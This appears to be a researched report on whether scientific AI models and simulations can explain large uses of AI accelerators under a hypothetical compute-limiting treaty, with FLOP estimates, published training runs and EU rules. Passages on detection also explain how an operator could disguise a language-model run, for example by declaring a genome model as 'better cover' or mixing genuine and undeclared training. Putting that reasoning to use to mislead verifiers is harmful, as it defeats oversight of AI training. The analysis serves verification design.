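# Scientific computing and scientific AI models as explanations for the use of AI accelerators

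## Why would the use of AI accelerators have to be explained, and what counts as a scientific explanation?

AI accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), that do many arithmetic operations in parallel. Chatbot companies buy them in large numbers, as do weather services, drug developers and physics laboratories. If states agreed to limit AI training by monitoring these chips, they would have to decide how to treat scientific users, and an operator under suspicion could say that its work was science.

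In a hypothetical case, a treaty limits AI training, and a national facility declares that 2,000 of its accelerators spent two months training a weather model. Another government in the treaty suspects that some or all of the chips were training a language model, and it asks the facility to show otherwise. No such treaty appears to be in force, but the chips, the weather models and the mutual suspicion already exist.

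### What the chips were doing

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. One NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU and common yardstick, does about 990 trillion of them a second at half precision, which means on numbers stored in 16 bits. Two thousand H100s running for sixty days could do at most about 10^25 FLOP (2,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second × 5.2 million seconds). Real programs fall short of this peak because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40 percent of the peak, the facility would have done about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The peak figure is awkward for the facility because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

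Training is the process that produces a model. A neural network is a long chain of matrix multiplications, and the numbers in the matrices, called parameters or weights, start out random. The training program feeds in examples, measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The program repeats these steps, often for weeks, and the whole process is called a training run. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an answer from an input, without changing the weights.

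Most language models and many recent scientific models share one design, the transformer. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are fragments of words in a language model, patches of the atmosphere in a weather model and amino acids in a protein model. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query with another token's key to get a score for how much the second token matters to the first, then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The token's new description is the average of the values in those proportions, or softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The formula is the same whatever the tokens stand for. An accelerator running a weather transformer therefore does much the same matrix multiplications as one running a language model, so inspecting the hardware will not settle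 the partner's doubt.

As a rule of thumb, training a plain transformer takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the input forward through the network and four to trace the error back. If the facility's weather model had ten billion parameters, 4 × 10^24 FLOP would correspond to roughly 67 trillion tokens, counting a token again each time it is reused. The partner may reasonably ask which weather records make up that total and how many times the model was trained on them.

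### Four activities under one word

The word "science" in a declaration can cover at least four activities, and they stand in very different relations to a limit on training.

Simulation, the oldest of them, divides the atmosphere, a plasma or a protein into small cells or particles and solves the equations of physics for each, one time step after another. Accelerators help because the same calculation repeats across millions of cells. The result is a forecast or a trajectory, and no network is trained, so there are no weights to keep. Simulations often need 64-bit numbers for accuracy, which AI chips handle far more slowly than 16-bit ones, so an hour of simulation and an hour of training on the same chip can give very different FLOP counts.

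The weather model in the invented case is a domain foundation model, a large model trained on data from one field and then used for many tasks within it. The facility really is training a model, with the same cycle of prediction, error and correction that a language-model company uses and possibly much of the same software. But the data are different, and the resulting model is narrower. A network trained only on pressure, wind and humidity data can forecast a storm but cannot write a computer program.

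An operator may also train a general-purpose model on scientific text, such as papers, textbooks, laboratory notes and code. "Scientific" then describes the training data. A model that learns to predict the next word in millions of articles must also learn language, and with it much that has nothing to do with chemistry or astronomy. Such a model may be useful to scientists and still be the kind of system that a training limit is meant to cover.

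Lastly, researchers may use a finished general-purpose model to search literature, write analysis code or plan experiments. This is inference, so a rule about training would not cover it. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for halting advanced AI development, points out in its *Summary* of its work on treaty verification that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so other states would need to check a claim such as "I'm only using these chips for inference". Some newer chips specialise in inference and would probably be inefficient for large training runs, if they worked at all, but MIRI expects that a determined state might use them anyway.

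### Why proposals follow the chips

Ideally, a treaty on dangerous AI would be based on what a model can do, but that is hard to determine even for the model's developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, concludes that current techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings are inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. The brief therefore focuses on computing power, for five reasons. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical objects and are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. States can withhold chips, unlike files, which anyone can copy. Chips are easy to count and measure. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90 percent of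 the most advanced AI chips.

Scientific users have to explain their AI accelerators because the rule is aimed at dangerous capability, but inspectors can measure only computing power. The board defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a weather model is not frontier AI at any size. But a count of chips or FLOP doesn't show how general a model is, and a big enough weather model would be flagged just as a language model would. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability, and scientific use is one case where it is imperfect.

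Counting chips may also miss some of the developers it should catch. The UN board notes that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a long study led from Oxford, assumes, as a precaution, that developers will learn to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. Both assumptions favour a lower threshold for scrutiny, which would bring in many more ordinary research clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, instead covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller work. The invented facility, which uses 2,000 chips for two months, is at the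 bottom of that range.

### The situation in December 2026

No agreement between states to limit or monitor AI training through chips appears to be in force. The UN board observes that the EU, the United States and China have passed domestic legislation or begun initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety and developers report on themselves, but it adds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Companies have made voluntary commitments, and Washington and Beijing are holding talks. Published drafts of international agreements include a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a treaty that would set a global cap on compute.

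The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while the State Council expected it "in November".

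On 10 November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the dialogue's agenda. He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention a limit on training. At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*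 reported that none of the written statements included this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. It is unclear whether the separate November round of the dialogue took place.

The understanding is unwritten and has no procedure behind it, so it is far from a regime in which one government could ask another what 2,000 chips had been doing. In relations between the United States and China, chips come up as a subject of export controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. The presidents are due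 to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. VOA quotes Donald Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Pressure for something stronger comes mostly from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, calling for federal law in an essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research runs continued.

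Amodei's fifth principle is a deliberate limit on the pace of the strongest models. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article, gives two ways of writing it into law. Legislators could either cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or forbid training or deploying models above a certain level of ability unless particular safeguards are in place. Amodei prefers the second and leaves the level to a regulator. Under a cap on computing, a weather centre would need an exemption or an explanation. Under a rule about ability it might need neither, but somebody would have to test its model to find out, and the available tests suit language models. OpenAI's leaders, who answered Amodei the same day, proposed to track progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, something weather models don't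 do.

### From a declaration to a request for an explanation

If states did adopt a compute agreement, the facility would first face questions about its paperwork. In the reporting model that the UN board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the computing checks the notification before granting access. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done, for instance from power meters, and check whether the declared uses add up to that total. They call this compute accounting; the comparison is also called compute reconciliation. Inspectors would ask for an explanation if the totals did not match, or if they matched but an entry looked odd. An entry that reads "weather model, 2,000 chips, two months" might look odd simply because it is large.

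Harack and colleagues call the two sides the Prover, who tries to show compliance, and the Verifier, who weighs the evidence. The Prover may have legitimate reasons to withhold information. The UN board warns that even basic facts such as location or capacity can reveal other strategic information, and a facility that runs weather models may run defence work on the same machines. But Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation practice, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a real violation, and that an agreement on AI could make the refusal itself a breach.

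Experts disagree about how much of this inspectors could do now. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about the computations inside data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but caution that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been stress-tested. The UN board reports that expert estimates for verification hardware in the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Nobody has yet run such a system between rival states, so these are all informed guesses.

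Even in a perfect system, a facility's answer would raise two separate questions. The first is whether the agreement permits the declared work, and the second is whether the facility did that work. An operator who trains a general-purpose model on scientific papers and openly declares it has told the truth but may still have broken the agreement. An operator who trains a language model but declares a weather model has lied, and chose the weather model because the agreement permits it. Lawyers and technical reviewers can consider whether the declared work is permitted using the treaty text and a description of the model. Checking whether the declaration is true requires evidence from the machines, the records or the staff.

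The framework of Baker and colleagues similarly keeps these apart. Its separate tasks include confirming that models and their outputs came about as the operator claims, that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, and that no computing went undeclared. Baker and colleagues also caution that a rule inspectors can verify perfectly may still miss its purpose, because someone has to show separately that staying under a given number of operations makes anyone safer.

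Which of the two questions matters more depends on the activity. A training limit would almost automatically permit simulation and research with a finished model, so the main question is whether the claim is true. With a general-purpose model trained on scientific text, both governments may often agree on what the facility did but disagree about whether it counts as science. The weather model raises both questions. Whether it is permitted depends on how the agreement treats large models of narrow scope. The claim could also be only partly true, since a facility might train a real weather model for three weeks and use the other five weeks for something else. It could then produce a working forecast model, genuine data and scientists who remember the project, even though the declaration was false. The partner's easiest check is to calculate whether training a weather model of the declared size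 could have used 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

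## How much computing do scientific models and simulations use?

A weather model that used the invented facility's 4 × 10^24 FLOP would have used far more computing than any that scientists have described. Weather and climate groups usually publish the size of a model, the number of chips or the number of days, so an outsider can estimate how big a normal run is. The completed weather runs below used less than a hundredth of the facility's total, and the largest that a weather group has projected would use about 15 percent of it. One genome model from 2025 used more than half as much computing as the facility did, so the partner would find the same total much harder to dispute if the declared use were a genome model.

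### Two ways to estimate a training run

The simpler estimate starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the speed the manufacturer states for a given number format, and utilisation is the share of it that a program achieves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size and cost of AI models, keeps a large database of such estimates. According to its *Biology AI Models Documentation*, large distributed runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of peak speed. The facility's figure of 4 × 10^24 came from this formula, with utilisation set at 40 percent.

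The alternative is to count the operations, with the rule of thumb for transformers:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of which is one base pair, or letter of DNA. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is approximate, partly because Evo 2 combines attention with a different kind of layer. Two thousand H100s running at 40 percent of peak would take about 33 days to do this computation.

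Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because the hardware formula depends on a guess about utilisation. Sometimes it uses both methods, as it did for DNABERT, an early DNA model. DNABERT's developers reported about 25 days of training on eight NVIDIA 2080 Ti cards, which comes to 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation. Counting operations gives 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded a value between the two, and it allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction even in its most confident entries.

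The gap is wider for xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists the model as having 100 billion parameters and being trained on one trillion amino-acid tokens, using 768 NVIDIA A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. Counting operations gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion half-precision operations a second, so 768 of them could have done 3.4 × 10^24 in those 163 days, and must have averaged about 18 percent of peak. Assuming 40 percent instead would give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than double the count.

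Such a gap can have innocent causes, since the dates probably include failures, restarts and idle time. But an inspector couldn't dismiss it, because the difference of about 7 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train four small language models like Llama-3.2-3B. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that training Llama-3.2-3B took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Some scientific programs use even less of the chip's computing capacity. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 weather model, is a graph neural network, which passes messages between points on a mesh of the globe. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, measured the published code at 2.97 × 10^13 FLOP for one forward pass. They multiplied this by 32 examples a step and 300,000 steps, then tripled it to include the backward pass, to get 8.6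 × 10^20 FLOP. A last phase, in which GraphCast learned to forecast up to twelve steps in a row, added 2.2 × 10^20, bringing the total to about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Google's 32 TPUv4 chips could have done about twenty times as much in the four weeks of training.

*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in five weather models run on H100s. Microsoft's Aurora, a transformer, reached 37.2 percent of peak, while GraphCast reached 1.03 percent because its chips spent most of their time waiting for memory. The paper's peak for 32-bit arithmetic is the number usually quoted for 16-bit arithmetic, so the percentages are more reliable for ranking the models than as exact measurements. The 36-fold difference means that two weather models can use the same number of chip-hours but perform very different amounts of computation. At 1 percent of peak, the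 facility's 2,000 chips would have done only about 10^23 FLOP in sixty days.

### Published runs

The table lists large or well-documented models, with some general-purpose ones for comparison. A dash stands for a missing figure. Only totals labelled "developers' figure" come from the people who trained the model.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Chips and time | FLOP | Basis of the total |
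|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weather and climate** | | | | | |
| GraphCast (2023) | 37 million | ERA5 weather archive | 32 TPUv4, 4 weeks | 1.1 × 10^21 | outside estimate |
| Aurora (2024) | 1.3 billion | weather, pollutants, sea state | – | 10^21 to 10^22 | rough guess from a similar model |
| ORBIT (2024) | 113 billion | 1.2 million simulated states, 2.5 passes | 49,152 GPUs, 2 hours | 5 × 10^21 | reported speed × time |
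| AERIS (2025), small | 1.3 billion | ERA5, 3 million samples | – | 2 × 10^22 | scaled down from the 40-billion version |
| AERIS (2025), large | 40 billion | ERA5, 3 million samples | 60,480 GPUs, about 15 hours | 6 × 10^23 | projected from a speed test |
| Plain transformer (2026) | 1.24 billion | ERA5, 14 passes | 64 A100s, 3.3 days | 2.25 × 10^21 | developers' figure |
| HealDA (2026) | – | ERA5 and observations | 8 H100s, 8.3 days | 2 × 10^21 | hardware, at 40% utilisation |
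| **Proteins and genomes** | | | | | |
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | 100 billion | 1 trillion amino acids | 768 A100s, up to 163 days | 6 × 10^23 | outside estimate |
| ESM3 (2024) | 98 billion | 2.8 billion proteins | – | 1.1 × 10^24 | developers' figure |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion base pairs | – | 2.2 × 10^24 | 6 × parameters × tokens |
| **Materials and physics** | | | | | |
| UMA (2025) | 1.4 billion, about 50 million active | 500 million atomic structures | – | – | – |
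| Walrus (2025) | 1.3 billion | simulations of 19 kinds | – | – | – |
| **General-purpose** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8 billion | 36 trillion tokens | – | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 × parameters × tokens |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | – | – | 6.7 × 10^24 | developers' figure |
| Grok 4 (2025) | – | – | – | about 5 × 10^26 | outside estimate |

Completed weather runs mostly used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Aurora's developers measured how it scales in GPU time rather than FLOP, so its entry is based on a comparison with the plain transformer of Subramanian and colleagues, which has a similar design and almost as many parameters. The run in *HealDA* (2026), a model that turns raw observations into a starting point for forecasts, took about 1,600 GPU-hours at a facility that had 2.9 million. Adapting an existing model takes even less computing. In *From Global to Local* (2026), researchers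 kept Aurora's weights fixed and trained only an add-on for regional forecasts, which took about ten hours a run on H100s.

The computing needed to reach a given level of skill is also falling. Subramanian and colleagues matched GraphCast's accuracy with a plain transformer of 204 million parameters, which took about six hours to train on 32 A100s. Training used 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 8.4 × 10^19 with fine-tuning, which is less than a tenth of GraphCast's total.

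#### Speed tests are not training runs

An operator looking for a precedent might point to ORBIT, a climate model from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a sustained 1.6 exaFLOP (1.6 × 10^18 operations) a second on 49,152 GPUs of the Frontier supercomputer. A month at that speed would come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the facility's total. But the speed was measured in a scaling test, in which engineers run a program on more and more chips to see how well its speed increases. Such a test can be short and doesn't need to produce a useful model.

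The training that Wang and colleagues completed was much smaller. They trained all four sizes of ORBIT for 2.5 passes over 1.2 million simulated states of the atmosphere. The largest, with 113 billion parameters, ran at 0.684 exaFLOP a second and needed 0.8 hours for each pass on the full 49,152 GPUs, so its pre-training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in total. The team compared how well each size fitted the training data, but the forecasts they compared with those of other systems came from the smallest version, with 115 million parameters.

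Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *AERIS*, ran versions of Argonne National Laboratory's AERIS model with 1.3 to 80 billion parameters on the laboratory's supercomputer, which is also called Aurora. The 40-billion version sustained 10.21 exaFLOP a second and processed 50 samples a second. The team calculated that a full training run of three million samples would take about 15 hours at that pace, for a projected total of roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The 1.3-billion version needs about a thirtieth as much computing per sample, so its full run would take closer to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Even the 40-billion version's run would have occupied the facility's 2,000 chips for only about nine of their sixty days.

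#### Biology is larger, but its growth has slowed

Protein and genome models are the only scientific models in the table that come near the facility's total. EvolutionaryScale reports that the largest version of its ESM3 model used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2 used about twice that. Epoch AI later surveyed 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, the latest from 2026. It has compute estimates for only a small subset, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so no model in the survey clearly used more compute than Evo 2.

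The training compute of biology models grew very quickly at first, then more slowly. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI found that it had risen eight- to tenfold a year over six years, about as fast as that of language models. With more models in the database, Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI dated the rapid growth to 2017–2021 and found a marked slowdown afterwards. Epoch AI then separated the models into two groups. Protein language models learn from raw sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, while specialised models such as AlphaFold predict one property, for instance a protein's shape. The biggest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the biggest specialised ones. Growth slowed to about 3.7-fold a year for protein language models after May 2021, and to about 2.2-fold a year for specialised models after May 2022.

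These rates are less certain than they look, because they come from 18 protein language models and 17 specialised ones. The plausible range for the second rate is 1.1 to 7.4, and the statistical evidence for a break is weak for protein language models. The broad picture still seems right, because a very large model would have attracted attention and Epoch AI is unlikely to have missed it.

Epoch AI's survey puts the largest biology training runs two orders of magnitude below those of frontier general-purpose models, which fits estimates of around 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Smaller general-purpose models overlap with scientific ones. *UberWeb* estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small but capable language model, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than Evo 2. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' report on the Swiss-built Apertus 70B, gives 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP for that model, somewhat more than the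 facility could have done at 40 percent of peak. The facility's total is therefore too small for a frontier model by 2026 standards, but more than enough for a useful chatbot.

#### Two fields without a usable total

Meta's UMA models predict the forces between atoms in molecules, catalysts and crystals. Meta trained them on about half a billion atomic structures, containing about 30 billion atoms in total. The largest version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for any one structure. If each atom counts as a token, the transformer formula gives about 10^19 FLOP for one pass over the data. This is surely far too low, because UMA is a graph network in which atoms exchange geometric information with all their neighbours, which takes many more operations per parameter.

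Walrus comes from Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that builds foundation models for science. It has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on simulations of fluids, plasmas and other continuous matter. It is similar in size to Aurora and may have used a similar order of computing, but parameter counts are a poor guide without the amount of training data. For both models, an inspector would have to ask the developers for chip-hours or a measured operation count.

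### How much training the data can support

Making a model bigger or training it for longer stops improving the results past some point. That point depends mostly on the data, and in several scientific fields outsiders can look up how much data there is.

The limit on training data is clearest for weather models. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made by combining old observations with a modern forecasting system. The commonly used part has about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022, on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. The archive grows by only 8,760 snapshots a year, and consecutive snapshots are very similar.

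Subramanian and colleagues tested how far additional computing improves models trained on the ERA5 archive. They trained transformers of up to 457 million parameters with budgets from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and the error fell steadily with more computing. They used these runs to derive a scaling law that predicts the best model size and amount of training for a given budget. They then trained two models beyond the tested range, with 3 × 10^20 and 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP. Both stopped improving before they reached the predicted accuracy. The larger one had been trained on the whole archive about 14 times over and had probably begun to memorise it. Stronger measures against memorising narrowed the gap between its results on training data and new data, but it still did not reach the predicted accuracy.

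The facility's claim implies that a ten-billion-parameter model processed about 67 trillion tokens. If every grid point is a token, the finest division possible, one pass over the hourly archive supplies 363 billion tokens, so training would have taken about 185 passes. Most models group the points into larger patches. With the four-by-four patches that Subramanian and colleagues used, the number of passes rises to almost 3,000. Fourteen passes at the finest division would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the declared total.

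The scaling law gives a similar answer. At 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the optimal model has about 100 billion parameters and makes roughly 350 passes over the archive. For a model of ten billion parameters, the optimal amount of computing is about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of what the facility used. These estimates are rough because they lie far outside the range that Subramanian and colleagues tested. But the error at that scale probably favours the operator, since the real models did worse than the law predicted.

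The facility could still reasonably reply that it might have trained on more than ERA5, for example on satellite readings, a finer regional archive or climate simulations, which ORBIT used. Yu and colleagues found that ten times as much training data could cut Aurora's error by a factor of up to 3.2, so more data would be worth having. But their experiments were small (around 10^18 FLOP, according to Subramanian and colleagues) and did not reach the point where the archive runs out. The facility would need to name the extra data, and the partner could then repeat the calculation.

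The total also includes experiments, since researchers normally try many versions of a model before the final run. Subramanian and colleagues used about 5,000 GPU-hours on their largest model and about 6,000 on scaling experiments and tuning. The study by Yu and colleagues, which covered five families of weather model, took over 430,000 GPU-hours. Even this large academic project used only about a seventh of the facility's chip time.

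#### Proteins, genomes, materials and physics

Protein models have more data to train on, but they also show signs of running out of it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, trained over 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters. When they repeated a standard database of 54 million sequences, models that predict the next amino acid improved less and less, and models that fill in hidden amino acids began to memorise the data. Meta's ESM-2, the most widely reused protein model, went through a similar database 45 times in training, and its 15-billion-parameter version was only slightly better than its three-billion-parameter version.

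Cheng and colleagues then added proteins from soil, seawater and other environmental samples, bringing their collection to 939 million proteins and 194 billion amino acids. The larger collection removed the problem at the scales they tested. Their scaling law implies that one pass over it suits a model of about five billion parameters that predicts the next amino acid, and that training this model would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Training xTrimoPGLM took a hundred times as much computation, so commercial developers have evidently judged it worthwhile to use more.

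The supply of public protein sequences also limits training compute. In early 2024, Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about seven billion distinct protein sequences. At around 200 amino acids each, the average in Cheng and colleagues' collection, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on all of them once would use about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the totals for xTrimoPGLM and ESM3. Using 10^25 FLOP to train a protein model would therefore require a much larger model, many passes over the data or a private source of data.

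Known protein structures are much scarcer. The Protein Data Bank, which collects experimentally measured structures, held about 213,000 in early 2024 and was growing by 6.5 percent a year. Developers can also train on the hundreds of millions of structures that AI systems have predicted, but these carry over the errors of the models that made them. The shortage may help explain why specialised models stay smaller than protein language models.

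DNA is the least restricted of these fields. GenBank, the main American archive, grew by 31 percent between 2022 and 2023, and sequencing continues to add new genomes. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would train a genome model with Evo 2's 40 billion parameters on about 17 trillion base pairs, less than twice what Evo 2 used, so the partner couldn't reject that claim because of its size. But Epoch AI's survey concludes that progress in biology seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on computing, which gives the partner a reason to ask what a larger run was for.

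In materials science and physics, scientists generate much of their data by computer. The half a billion structures used to train UMA come from quantum-mechanical calculations, and Walrus was trained on fluid and plasma simulations. A laboratory can generate more data whenever it has spare computing, so there is no fixed amount of data against which to compare the computing used for training. Atomic models still improve with scale, according to UMA's developers, who fitted their own scaling laws. An inspector could instead ask for the simulations, which leave behind large files and their own records of computer use.

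These limits suggest rough expectations for a single run, though one well-documented counterexample could change any of them. Anyone claiming a weather run above about 10^23 FLOP would need to name data beyond ERA5. The precedents reach about 10^24 FLOP for proteins and a few times that for genomes. No similar figure is available for materials or physics. A total within these ranges makes an explanation plausible but does not confirm it. Someone hiding a language model could choose a field where the expected total is high, so "genome model" is a better cover than "weather model".

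### Simulations

A lack of training data doesn't limit the size of a simulation. Halving the width of a climate model's grid cells in all three directions gives it eight times as many cells. The model usually also needs time steps half as long, so the same forecast takes about sixteen times as much computing. A researcher can nearly always justify a finer grid, a longer period or more repetitions with slightly different starting conditions. The large size of a declared simulation is therefore weak evidence that the declaration is false.

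The largest public supercomputers exist mainly to run scientific models and simulations, and they are far larger than the facility. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has 9,472 nodes with four AMD MI250X accelerators each, for a total of 37,888, according to *Boosting Earth System Model Outputs And Saving PetaBytes in their Storage* (2024). The facility's 2.9 million chip-hours would take all of Frontier a little over three days. Large projects on Frontier receive hundreds of thousands of node-hours a year, and half a million node-hours equal two million accelerator-hours. A single simulation project can therefore use nearly as much accelerator time as the run that worries the partner.

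The operation counts look much smaller because 64-bit arithmetic is slower. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant digits, compared with about three for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Rounding errors can build up over millions of time steps and spoil a simulation, while neural networks tolerate them well. Multiplying 64-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying 16-bit ones, and each number is four times as much data to move.

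The Swiss supercomputer Alps has 10,752 AI-oriented, H100-class GPUs. Its 64-bit peak is 354 petaFLOP (3.54 × 10^17 operations) a second, or about 33 trillion operations a second per GPU. Each GPU can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, thirty times as many. The supercomputer Frontier uses AMD's MI250X, which was designed more with simulation in mind. Frontier's 64-bit peak of 1.71 exaFLOP a second works out to 45 trillion operations a second per accelerator. Hatanpää and colleagues give the accelerator's 16-bit peak as 383 trillion, eight or nine times as many.

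The ratio for converting 64-bit operations into 16-bit ones depends on the chip. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for number format, which matters little when it compares neural networks with one another but could mislead someone comparing a simulation with a training run. Suppose an operator truthfully declares 10^23 FLOP of 64-bit simulation on H100s. That is far less than Evo 2's training compute, but the chips could have done about 3 × 10^24 16-bit operations in the same time, if both programs ran at the same share of the chips' peak speed for their number format. Limits written in FLOP, such as the EU's 10^25, concern training and would not apply to the simulation itself. For compute reconciliation, chip-hours are the safer common unit, with the chip model and number format written beside them.

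Most simulations also run well below peak speed because the chips wait for data from memory, as GraphCast's did. Simulations are starting to mix number formats. *Boosting Earth System Model Outputs And Saving PetaBytes in their Storage* reproduced global surface temperatures with only 64-bit arithmetic, and again with mixtures of 64-bit and shorter numbers, down to 16 bits (half precision). An operator who says a simulation ran partly in half precision may be telling the truth, so an inspector would need to see the program's settings as well as the total amount of computing.

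## Where do existing laws and draft agreements draw the line between science and frontier AI?

Even if the partner accepts that the facility trained a weather model, the two governments would still have to decide whether their treaty permits one of that size. The European Union, the United States government and some American states have written rules that separate the most capable AI from the rest, and researchers have drafted a treaty that does so using numerical thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for singling out such models. People could misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical and biological weapons, and more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones.

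Three models from the previous section show how the rules differ. The first is a small weather model, a plain transformer that Subramanian and colleagues trained on the ERA5 archive with 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP. The second is Evo 2, a genome model trained with about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The third is Grok 4, xAI's large language model, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Existing laws and draft agreements draw the line using five properties: how much computing the model's training took, what kind of output it produces, how wide a range of tasks it can do, what its developer says it is for, and whether the work makes AI in general more capable. Most combine two or more of these.

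### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that offer AI in the European market. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data but gives no figure. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

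Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose, as a first indication, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. By the formula for transformers, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose those kinds of output because a model that can produce them can do many different things.

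A model that meets both conditions may still be too narrow to qualify, and a smaller one may qualify if it does a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines give weather modelling as an example of work that is not general enough. They are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them and judge each case separately.

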